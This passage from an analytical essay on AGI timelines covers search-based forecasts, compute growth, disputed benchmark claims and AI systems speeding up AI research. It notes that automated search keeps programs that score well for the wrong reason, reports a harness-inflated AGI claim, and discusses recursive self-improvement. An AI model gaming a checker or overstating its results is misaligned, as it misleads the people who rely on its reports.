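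Demski also doubts that the need for so much data is fundamental. In the BabyLM Challenge, researchers train language models on roughly as much language as a person learns from. With some design changes and more passes over the same text, these models reached the level of GPT-2, which was released in 2019. This shows that the need for data can shrink, but not that the same changes would work for a model at today's level.

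### Waiting for the next paradigm

Scott Alexander takes a different approach in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He supposes that the sceptics are right and AGI does need a new paradigm, and asks how long that would take. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. The transformer is nine years old, so the median wait for an advance of similar size is another nine years. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after *n* more years is

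9/(9 + *n*)

This equals 75% when *n* is 3, so there is a 25% chance of such an advance within three years. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after about five years. He adds that the number of researchers has grown quickly and that companies already have the compute to scale up a new method immediately.

His formula is for a search with an unknown chance of success. A forecaster can give an insight a probability even if nobody can schedule it. The weak step is assuming that a new paradigm will be the right one, since the next advance as big as the transformer might not be the one AGI needs. If AGI needs two such advances, and each independently has a 25% chance of arriving within three years, the chance of having both by then is about 6%.

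Erdil (2025), in the Epoch AI essay *What AI can currently do is not the story*, agrees that trends are a poor guide to abilities AI doesn't have yet, but thinks relying on them makes forecasts too cautious. For example, a table of what AI could do, published by the AI researcher Andrew Ng in 2016, didn't mention answering questions, generating images, programming or mathematics. Erdil would extend trends only for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level, and estimate the rest from what the human brain needs to do them.

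By Erdil's figures, developers can already match the brain's computing speed and, for most tasks, the computation and data of a human upbringing, but they lack an equally good learning algorithm. He assumes that finding one will take at most 10⁴⁵ FLOP, a limit on the useful computation evolution could have performed. Suppose the field has used 10³⁰ FLOP so far, the upper end of his range, and that this total will grow a thousandfold by 2030. The field will then have covered three of the fifteen remaining factors of ten, which gives a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by that date. Erdil halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true probability should be higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

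Davidson made a similar calculation with a lower ceiling. Erdil therefore treats finding the missing part as a search, although he is more optimistic than most people who do so.

### Do small improvements add up?

If no single insight is missing, ordinary improvements to language models might eventually produce AGI. Some critics reply that small changes accumulate into something new only when a search is continuous. Evolution can alter a genome a little at a time, and training can do the same with a model's weights, as long as the intermediate versions work. Inventors have no such path between technologies, and they didn't develop the aeroplane by adjusting carriages or the atomic bomb by adjusting TNT.

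Those who expect steady progress answer that it only requires many separate sources of improvement. In one informal contest, programmers cut the training time of a small language model by a factor of 15 with 21 innovations, which were spread over almost every part of the system and saved an average of about 12% each. Even the transformer followed several years of work on attention, and by one reading of the records it changed the rate of progress in language modelling by less than a factor of two.

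The two sides are partly arguing about different things, performance and design. Performance can improve smoothly even when the design changes completely. Cars did not descend from horses, but the first cars were only a little better than horses at getting people around. A trend forecaster needs only performance to improve smoothly, while someone listing the remaining engineering work also has to know which design will win. Alexander relies on performance improving smoothly across designs when he suggests that if language models stop improving, a new paradigm would probably take over from that point and continue at the same rate.

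### What would change their minds

Demski says he would expect AGI later if models keep needing so much data and failing at novel problems. Writing in 2025, he found that they made basic mistakes in category theory, a branch of mathematics, as soon as he moved away from textbook questions. AI systems have become much better at mathematics since then, so that example is now weak support for Benson-Tilsen. Benson-Tilsen's list of the models' failings suggests what would count against him, such as a model that forms new concepts from as little experience as a child has.

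Optimists have challenged sceptics to build a test that AI systems can't pass until someone finds the idea they say is missing, since models keep mastering the tests people propose. Sceptics object that researchers prefer tests a program can score, and that language models learn those fastest. They suggest having a model complete freelance jobs or a university degree on its own. A METR researcher replied that he would like to measure freelance work, but that a degree would be much harder to test because it takes people years.

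For Alexander, the important sign would be that larger models stop getting better. He expects a few months of confusion before companies find a replacement, so a plateau lasting several years would count against him. Naam wants AI companies, especially Anthropic, to publish more data on real work. Mowshowitz comes closest to giving a deadline. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if developers had nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028 despite making no effort to slow down.

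## Which features of AI research make the historical comparisons weak?

Forecasters who use past technologies to predict when AGI will arrive assume that AI research works much as earlier research did. The table lists eight features of AI research that give reason to doubt this. Each feature was also present in some earlier technology, but no earlier technology seems to have had all eight.

| Feature of AI research | Assumption it breaks | Effect on the expected wait | Earlier technology that shared it |
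|---|---|---|---|
| Compute grows several-fold a year | Each year brings about as many trials as the last | Shorter | Fission bomb |
| Researchers can measure partial success | Only complete success is evidence | Shorter while scores rise | Turbojet |
| One method serves many tasks | Each advance needs its own search | Shorter | Steam engine |
| Copies cost almost nothing | A working device takes decades to spread | Shorter, but only once it works | X-rays |
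| Early versions sell | Money may run out before success | Shorter | Steam engine |
| Ideas may get harder to find | A trial is as likely to succeed now as before | Longer | Computer chips |
| Chips and power are limited | Effort can keep growing at its recent pace | Longer | Fission bomb |
| Nobody has fixed the goal | Everyone will recognise success | Unclear | Powered flight |

### More compute, more trials?

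According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four- to sixfold.

If the number of trials grew that fast, the wait for a success would be much shorter. Suppose each trial has a known 2% chance of success. With one trial a year, half of such searches succeed within 34 years. If the number of trials starts at one a year and grows 5% annually, half succeed within about 20 years. If it grows fivefold annually, half succeed within about three years.

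More compute doesn't always mean more trials. Suppose researchers can judge an idea only by testing it in a model as large as the best current one, and a company can run ten such tests this year. If it has five times the compute next year but each test also needs five times as much, it can still run only ten. If tests the size of this year's are still good enough, it can run fifty. Gundlach's work on the transformer, whose advantage grew with scale, suggests that smaller tests would miss some of the best ideas.

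Companies have compute to spare for experiments. Final training runs account for a minority of their spending on research and development compute, according to a March 2026 newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

Davidson's definition, which counts each 1% increase in the largest training run as a trial, falls between these extremes. Fivefold annual growth gives about 160 trials every year, however large the budgets become. Counting each 1% increase in the number of AI papers as a trial instead gives about ten a year.

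The Manhattan Project also expanded quickly, but only after chemists had discovered fission, so the growth sped up engineering more than search. In 1934, a fraction of its budget could have paid Szilard to test every known element, which might have revealed fission several years earlier.

### Measuring partial success

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) measures the partial progress that a count of failed years leaves out. It combines many benchmarks into one scale by giving each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and fitting them to the formula

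expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *a* sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Some models have taken both an old, easy test and a new, hard one, which allows Epoch AI to place the two tests on the same scale even if the newest models never take the old test.

The best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first versions of o1 in September 2024. Models without o1's kind of reasoning training have improved by 6 points a year, so much of the recent progress came with a change of method.

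Rising scores make AGI more likely to arrive soon than the count of failures alone implies, and a long plateau would make it less likely. It is harder to say how much scores should change a forecast, because nobody knows what ECI score AGI would have, or whether any score on today's benchmarks would be enough. Turbojet engineers, by contrast, could calculate the efficiency their engine needed, so when they measured 65%, they knew how much improvement remained.

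### One method for many tasks

Davidson's forecast was much lower if AGI still required several independent achievements instead of one, so it matters how many of them a single method could supply.

A general method can improve AI at many tasks without improving it at all of them at the same time. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, does office work, writes software, proves theorems and finds security flaws, but its gains were uneven. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 64.6% on a set of scientific computing tasks, up from 22.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 41.4% on office automation, up from 18.1%. On a life-science benchmark it gained less than half a point. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Artificial Analysis, an outside testing firm, found the model had got worse at some work, including banking support and scientific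 programming in Python.

Fisher and Severini (2025) note in *Making AI Inevitable* that economists often treat AI as a general-purpose technology, one that can spread through a whole economy instead of a few industries. The steam engine was another, but it spread slowly because engineers had to redesign it for each new use. Developers can adapt a language model much faster because they can retrain it without building new machinery.

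### Copying and selling

A developer can distribute a trained model almost immediately. OpenAI planned to give all its paying ChatGPT subscribers access to Astra within days of the launch. X-rays spread nearly as fast because laboratories already owned the tubes needed to produce them, just as most of OpenAI's customers already own a computer.

Copying an AI system helps it spread faster once it is useful, but does little to shorten the search for it. Copies also cost money to run. OpenAI charged developers $50 for each million tokens that Astra generated, and users still have to reorganise their work around it, which is partly why Brooks expects even software to take about twenty years to deploy at scale.

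AI companies can sell each partial success, whereas Babbage had nothing useful to sell until his whole machine was finished. Investors in AI therefore don't have to wait decades for their first return. Epoch AI reports that rapid growth in revenue and funding has allowed OpenAI and Anthropic to expand their compute faster than the world's total compute has grown. Early sales also funded the development of steam power, since mine owners bought pumping engines long before anyone could build a locomotive.

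Customers pay for what they can use now, though, which may not be the work that leads to AGI. If AGI depends on an idea with no early commercial use, a company would have to choose to spend its sales revenue on it. A company might do so because, as Fisher and Severini suggest, companies and governments that think AGI is inevitable have a strong incentive to get there first. They argue that if AGI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

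### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The search models assume that the underlying chance of success stays the same from one trial to the next. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, present evidence that it often falls. They write growth as a product:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

For decades, the number of components on a computer chip doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. By 2020, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity in chips had fallen to less than an eighteenth of its earlier level. Bloom and colleagues found sharp declines everywhere they looked, across industries, products and firms. Fisher and Severini cite the Bloom group's estimate that research productivity overall halves about every 13 years. Research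 effort would therefore have to increase by about 5.5% a year to keep growth steady.

AI research has grown much faster than that, measured by either papers or compute. But the 13-year figure may be too optimistic for a fast-growing field. In Kortum's model, improvements become rarer as researchers make more attempts, not as time passes. If AI researchers do 13 years' worth of searching in one year, they may use up the easy ideas just as quickly.

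In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) dispute that ideas are getting harder to find. They followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years and found that the average number of patents per unit of research input rose. Firms whose patents grew faster also had faster productivity growth, and this relationship stayed fairly steady. The part of firms' growth not accounted for by patents declined.

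Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, because a firm that starts patenting smaller inventions will seem more productive. The steady link between patents and productivity growth is some evidence that this didn't happen on a large scale. If Fort and colleagues are right, AI forecasters should worry less about running out of ideas and more about how much effect each idea has in use.

A post on the Progress Forum, *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"*, accepts that ideas get harder to find, but argues that people also get better at finding them, with better tools and more researchers. Growth depends on which effect is stronger. Since growth has sped up over most of history, the post concludes that people's ability to find ideas has generally improved faster than the difficulty has risen. AI systems that do research could improve that ability further.

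When ideas get harder to find, advances take longer mainly if research effort can't grow fast enough to compensate. Moore's law fits this account well. Ideas for improving chips became far harder to find, yet chips kept improving for decades because companies kept hiring more researchers.

### How long can compute keep growing?

The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, while that of the largest training runs is growing fivefold. AI companies can sustain the difference for a while because they don't yet use most of the world's AI chips. But at these rates, the largest run's share of the world's capacity would double every year. If that share were 5% today, it would reach 100% in a little over four years.

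Epoch AI expects growth at the leading companies to depend more directly on chip production within a few years. Production would then have to speed up to maintain the pace, and spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

Developers have also been making training runs longer, by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a developer would do better to start later with better chips and methods. It expects the longest runs to reach that limit around 2027. Longer runs supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Without that contribution, fivefold growth would slow to roughly threefold, unless developers add chips faster or connect more data centres.

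A slowdown would matter a great deal if capabilities depend on the logarithm of compute, as the scaling laws and Kortum's record-breaking model suggest. Suppose fivefold growth now doubles the time horizon every four months. With 2.5-fold growth, each doubling would take

4 × ln 5/ln 2.5 ≈ 7 months

If companies stopped increasing their spending, compute would grow only as fast as chips got cheaper, about 49% a year. Each doubling would then take about 16 months. These figures are calculated as if all progress came from compute, so better algorithms or data would reduce the slowdown.

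The limits may not take effect soon. Epoch AI thinks current trends will probably continue until 2030. It estimates that the largest known data centre, in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and expects a Meta site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. Compute is one part of AI progress that people can schedule. Data centres of that kind take about two years to build, so forecasters can predict much of the next two years' capacity.

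Shortages delayed earlier technologies by very different amounts. The Manhattan Project overcame its lack of uranium-235 by spending heavily, but Germany never solved its shortage of metals for jet engines.

### When has the search succeeded?

In March 2026 ARC Prize, a nonprofit that builds tests of general intelligence, released ARC-AGI-3. The benchmark puts a model in unfamiliar turn-based games without telling it the rules or the aim. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the score for each level is

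(human actions/AI actions)²

up to a maximum of 1. A model that takes ten times as many actions as a person therefore earns only 1%, even if it solves the level. People had solved every game, while the best model scored 0.37%. ARC Prize said the test would warn when true AGI arrived, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*.

Six months later, Astra got two very different scores depending on its harness, the software around a model that controls what the model remembers and which tools it can use. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with a standard harness, which works with any company's model and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long sessions.

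OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the benchmark and published the higher figure. In July, it had argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness understated what its models could do. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

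ARC Prize called Astra a step change but said it was not claiming the model was AGI. When it launched the benchmark, it had warned that a top score would not prove a model was AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite endings, which much of life lacks.

The choice of harness affects how large Astra's improvement over its predecessor appears. TNW points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the standard harness. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% on the standard harness with 7.8%, still a very large jump. But agreeing on a harness wouldn't settle whether Astra is AGI. ARC Prize measured both of Astra's scores itself and still rejected the claim that Astra is AGI.

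AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Brockman nor Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, named a definition, test or threshold when they said that AGI had arrived. A researcher quoted by Information Age doubts there will ever be a single test for AGI, because the intelligence is supposed to be general. People had a similar argument in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 did well on an earlier ARC benchmark. Fortune (2024) reported that François Chollet, who created the benchmark, said o3 wasn't AGI because it still failed some simple tasks.

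This disagreement leaves no generally accepted way to measure the concept-to-practice gap for AGI. On Brockman's view, AGI took 70 years from the Dartmouth workshop, close to the 75-year median for Davidson's 11 technologies. On ARC Prize's view, AGI still does not exist in 2026. The gap gets longer as the definition gets stricter, and it would never end if people raised the standard each time a model met it.

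Aviation had a similar dispute. In 1914 Glenn Curtiss modified Langley's failed machine and got it briefly into the air. The Smithsonian then displayed it as the first aeroplane capable of carrying a person in sustained flight, and didn't withdraw that claim until 1942. The dispute was partly about the modifications, much like the argument over harnesses, but people at least agreed on what it meant to fly.

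### Birds and brains

Some people treat the human brain as proof that AGI can be built. Brains are physical objects that produce general intelligence, so no law of nature forbids it. Birds gave aviators the same kind of proof about flight, so it is useful to consider how much that proof helped them.

Inventors knew from birds that something heavier than air could fly, but not how a person could do it. Many copied the flapping wings, which were a poor model for a machine as heavy as a person. Cayley made progress by departing from the bird's design, but the Wrights still didn't fly until 94 years later, because nobody could learn from a bird how to make a light engine.

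The turbojet and the fission bomb had no comparable model in nature, yet the turbojet took seven years from idea to first working device and the bomb took twelve. The three cases give no reason to expect a short wait just because a natural example exists, though they can't show that such examples are useless.

The proof also has a small effect in Davidson's formula. Suppose someone starts from a first-trial probability of 1/300 but thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI is impossible. If nobody has built AGI by the end of 2026, the chance that someone builds it in the following ten years is about 2.0%. Becoming certain that AGI is possible raises that chance only to 2.6%. The proof has a larger effect for someone who had thought AGI was probably impossible.

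Some philosophers reject the argument altogether. John Searle and Colin McGinn, whom Fisher and Severini discuss, doubted that anyone could build intelligence without biology. If they are right, the brain proves only that living tissue can be intelligent. The aeroplane would have refuted a similar claim that flight requires feathers, because anyone could see that it had left the ground. Intelligence is harder to confirm, since Fisher and Severini argue that recognising it depends partly on the observer's own beliefs about what it is. That is a serious difficulty for deciding when AGI has arrived, but less so for a particular capability advance, because a program that translates well is useful whether or not anyone calls it intelligent.

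The brain is most useful as evidence about efficiency. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a person's brain uses in a 90-minute session on its games would cost about 0.6 cents if bought as electricity. Its best run of Astra cost almost $19,000. The two figures cover different numbers of games, and the brain's includes only energy, but the gap is so large that much cheaper intelligence must be physically possible. Birds were evidence that flight needed little power long before anyone built a pedal-powered aeroplane.

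### Faults in the lists of past technologies

The historical samples would have problems even if AI research were just like earlier research. The most serious is that lists of technologies usually contain only successes. An unfinished project has no completion time to record, so forecasters tend to leave it out.

There is a simple way to include such projects. If every project has the same constant chance of success each year, the best estimate of that chance is

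yearly chance = number of successes/total years of trying

An unfinished project adds to the total years of work but not to the number of successes. Suppose each of Davidson's 11 technologies took exactly 75 years, his median, and people have worked on each unfinished project for a century.

| Projects on the list | Total years of trying | Yearly chance | Chance of success within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
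| 11 successes | 825 | 1/75 | 12.6% |
| 11 successes, 11 unfinished | 1,925 | 1/175 | 5.6% |
| 11 successes, 25 unfinished | 3,325 | 1/302 | 3.3% |

Adding one unfinished project for every success cuts the base rate by more than half. Davidson's cautious figure of 1/300 is about right if there are slightly more than two unfinished projects per success.

Nobody knows the true number of unfinished projects. Fusion power stations clearly count, but perpetual motion machines probably don't, since physics rules them out and including them would make technologies that are possible look harder. Inventors who gave up also left fewer records than those who succeeded. A list of successes that includes recent technologies is biased towards quick ones, because a project that began in 1980 could appear on a list made in 2026 only if it took no more than 46 years.

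Historians also choose start dates after they know which technologies succeeded. They could say the aeroplane took about four centuries from Leonardo's sketches, 94 years from Cayley's paper, or four years from the Wrights' first serious work in 1899. They usually trace a successful device back through the ideas that led to it and ignore earlier attempts that led nowhere, which can make the wait look too short. But they can also make it look too long by starting with a vague idea that nobody seriously pursued. A forecaster who dates AI from 1956, when serious work on it began, should therefore date the other technologies the same way.

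The small number of cases matters less than which cases are on the list. If the constant-chance model is correct, 11 successes in 825 years give a 90% range for the yearly chance of about 1/134 to 1/49. Adding 25 unfinished projects moves the estimate to 1/302, well outside that range. The range also assumes that the 11 cases are independent, which is doubtful for real inventions. The Second World War, for instance, sped up work on the atomic bomb, the jet engine and the computer.

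### Is the dispute really about history?

Fisher and Severini argue that people who disagree about AGI mostly disagree about the history and future of technological change, not about the machines. They call those who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics". Anyone who takes a side must answer three questions, at least implicitly: whether intelligence without biology is possible and recognisable, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology, and whether progress will accelerate, stay steady or stagnate. Fisher and Severini think science can't prove any of the answers.

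The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis have long disagreed about whether technology grows exponentially. Kurzweil used data that Modis had collected to argue that it does. Modis thinks the same data show the middle of an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. The two curves look almost alike until growth slows, so it's impossible to tell from earlier data which one is right.

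Extrapolating growth and fitting S-curves have both produced bad forecasts. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams predicted from the growth of coal production that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Modis fitted an S-curve in 2005 and expected internet use to level off at around 72%. Fisher and Severini report that internet use has since reached about 92% in the United States and is still rising.

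Their argument explains much of the disagreement over reference classes. Nobody can calculate which class AGI belongs in, so people choose one based on what they think drives technological change.

But technical evidence also changes people's minds. Lifland and his colleagues moved their dates in November 2026 because METR had examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, not because their view of past technologies had changed. People can also investigate whether a model can learn continually, whether small experiments predict large ones and how many chips factories can make. Fisher and Severini wrote in January 2025, when forecasters had much less evidence of this kind.

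They also say that anyone who thinks AGI is on the horizon must argue that technology will keep progressing exponentially. This is too demanding. METR's trend needs to last only a few more years to reach month-long tasks, and Davidson's calendar-year formula gives AGI some chance in every decade without assuming exponential growth. Someone who claims that AGI is certain to arrive soon has much more to prove.

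## What changes when AI systems do part of the research?

The time a search takes depends on how many candidates researchers have to test, how long each test takes and how many tests they can run at once:

search time = (candidates needed × time per test)/(tests running at once)

Suppose a team has to test 200 ideas before one works, and can test four at a time. Each test takes a working week, with two days spent writing the code and analysing the results and three waiting for a training run to finish. The search takes 50 weeks.

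An AI system that did all the coding and analysis instantly would cut each test to three days and the whole search to 30 weeks. Waiting takes up 60% of the time, so however good the system is at everything else, research goes only 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering:

overall speed-up = 1/(*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*)

Here *w* is the share of the time that AI leaves unchanged and *s* is how many times faster it makes the rest. If *w* is 0.6, making the coding and analysis ten times faster makes the research 1.56 times faster overall, so most of the benefit comes long before that work is instant. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the same law has applied at Anthropic, where human review became the slowest step as its model Claude wrote more of the code.

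The limit of 1.7 assumes that the team still needs 200 tests and that training runs take as long as before. If AI suggested better ideas and the team needed only 100 tests, the search would take 15 weeks instead of 30. In this example, that helps more than instant coding does. Running eight tests at once would halve the time again, but the team would need twice as many chips.

AI might also shorten the runs themselves. Anthropic gives each new model the code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. According to BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*, the average speed-up rose from 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to 52 times with Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster. But engineers have presumably spent years speeding up the code for a company's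 largest runs, so there would be much less to gain there.

Some research also involves little waiting. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* argues that many improvements after a model's initial training come mainly from clever researchers thinking of new tricks, so plentiful AI labour could speed them up without much more compute. If waiting took only 20% of the time in such work, the maximum speedup would be 5 times instead of 1.7.

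Amdahl's law applies to planned engineering too, since faster programmers can't speed up the construction of a data centre.

### Search with an automatic checker

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, searches for algorithms. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and a second program, the evaluator, that scores each attempt. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that a language model alters some of the best programs found so far, the evaluator scores the results, and the cycle repeats. In the version that *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes, the system keeps a new program only if it is correct and ranks near the top. AlphaEvolve also tries to keep a varied set of programs, for instance in length and complexity, which resembles novelty search.

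This is directed search, and its candidates are better than those of older genetic algorithms, which altered programs at random and mostly broke them. A language model has learned from a great deal of working code, so its changes are more likely to be sensible. In Simonton's terms, *v* is above zero, though the evaluator still rejects most of what the model writes.

*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists uses that include scheduling work in data centres, designing circuits and speeding up matrix multiplication, the main calculation in a neural network. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, where repeated use of a method from 1969 takes 49. DeepMind also reported that AlphaEvolve had made one piece of the code for training Gemini, Google's language model, 23% faster, which shortened the training by 1%. That piece must therefore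 have taken up only about a twentieth of the training time.

Other groups have since built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes one with open code that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, so the method doesn't depend on one company's software. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several that work on AI itself. Andrej Karpathy's Autoresearch repeatedly edits the training code of a small transformer and measures whether the result has improved. The Darwin Gödel Machine edits the code of programming agents and keeps versions according to their scores on programming tests. A system from the company Prime Intellect searched for faster ways to train a small language model and, by the company's account, beat the best human result it was compared with.

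All of these systems need a checker because they produce so many candidates. A program that takes ten seconds per candidate can check 10,000 of them on one computer in about 28 hours, while a person who needs an hour for each would take five working years.

Someone also has to write the checker, and it has to measure the right thing, because the search will keep any program that scores well, even if for the wrong reason. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that specialists using AlphaEvolve worked for many months to discover the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions. Much of the human work had moved from finding a solution to specifying the goal, and a count of candidates tested per hour leaves out the months this took.

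### Research without a checker

No program can yet score whether a piece of research has answered an interesting question well. To test AI on such work, Kirgis and colleagues took questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but weren't yet public, so the AI couldn't look up the findings. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike its training data. For each question, an AI agent (a model that uses a computer to carry out a long task by itself) running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and separate credit for GPUs. The papers' authors then graded what it wrote.

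The agents did all the engineering. They repaired GPU machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a fault in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors.

But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with reasonable ideas, similar to the authors' own early ones, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches in its first fourteen hours and never tried another, though it had 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. AI reviewers kept rejecting the drafts, often for the same reasons the human experts later gave.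 The agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Hasty testing means a search needs more tests, because it rejects good ideas. Suppose one idea in fifty would work. If a careful test detects a good idea 90% of the time, researchers need about 56 tests on average to find one. If a hasty test detects it only 30% of the time, they need about 167. An agent that tests this hastily has to work three times as fast as a careful researcher to find good ideas at the same rate.

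The team repeated the second experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software. This agent found and used a real-world dataset, which was an improvement, but it also ran weak experiments and produced nothing new. It mismanaged its budget in the opposite way by spending the $3,000 in just over two days.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were grading, and might have preferred their own approach. The core team also disclosed that some of its members were known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. But scores this low are hard to attribute to bias alone, and the team released the reviews so that others could judge. The choice of model is a more serious limitation, because Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest system, and Anthropic had deliberately limited what Fable 5 could do in frontier AI research.

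It is also unclear how much AI progress requires research of this kind. Patel and Han's experiments suggest that most progress comes from better filters for training data. If so, a program can score each attempt at a better filter, and agents could speed up progress a great deal without being able to write a publishable paper.

### What the laboratories report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering and research. Engineering covers tasks such as writing code and overseeing training, which resemble the jobs listed in the design model. AI has most clearly sped up engineering. AI also speeds up search where a program can check the candidates, but there is much less evidence that it can choose what to search for or recognise when to start again.

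Anthropic has tested that kind of judgement by giving its models records of research sessions and asking for the next step. Mythos Preview chose a better step than the researcher 64% of the time, up from about 50% for models from late 2025. But BeInCrypto notes that the records stopped just before the researcher took a wrong turn. The test therefore shows that the model can often avoid a mistake a person made, but it didn't measure how often the model would make one where the person chose well.

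In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, it uses an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. From Slack messages and other internal records, Anthropic concluded that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and no area that Anthropic measured had reached AL5. Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to make the ratings.

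The share of the work that Claude leads does not directly measure how much faster the work gets done. If that share took no time and everything else stayed the same, all the work would take 74% as long, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or lower, because people still have to supervise it and wait for training runs.

According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. This is a more modest judgement than the rise from 1% to 26% might suggest.

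Other measures give larger numbers. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did before 2025. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that this implies each researcher's output had more than doubled, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites two surveys in which people estimated their own gains. Anthropic's researchers estimated a factor of about 4 with Mythos Preview, while technical workers surveyed by METR estimated factors from 1.4 to 2.

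| Measure | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| AI research work that Claude "leads" | 26% | Anthropic's records, which its own models rated |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times the earlier rate | Anthropic's records |
| Researchers' productivity with Mythos Preview | About 4 times | Anthropic staff's estimates of themselves |
| Technical workers' productivity | 1.4 to 2 times | Workers' estimates of themselves, in a METR survey |
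| Pace of Anthropic's research | Faster, but less than doubled | Anthropic's judgement |
| Agents' papers that the original authors accepted | 0 of 2 | Outside researchers |

These figures can all be right. If staff work four times as fast but 60% of research time is spent waiting, research as a whole goes only 1.4 times as fast. The same gain for staff would double the overall pace only if waiting fell to a third of research time.

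Self-estimates are also unreliable. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticised Anthropic for judging an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, mainly on a survey of 16 staff, and cited research showing that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. The review also objected that AI could substantially speed up research long before automating all of it.

OpenAI's figures are no easier to interpret. In July 2026 it reported that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. This shows that OpenAI values the tools, but the share could have been tiny at the start. OpenAI also advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page system card, OpenAI's technical account of the release, doesn't mention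 this.

*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concludes that nearly all the evidence on this subject depends on what companies choose to release. The main exception is METR's November assessment of Anthropic, though it is partly redacted.

### Can the feedback sustain itself?

If AI speeds up AI research, the research should produce better AI, which could speed up research further. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would keep accelerating progress without more researchers or chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Automating all research wouldn't guarantee it, because the difficulty of finding new ideas could grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

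In their model, acceleration sustains itself if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

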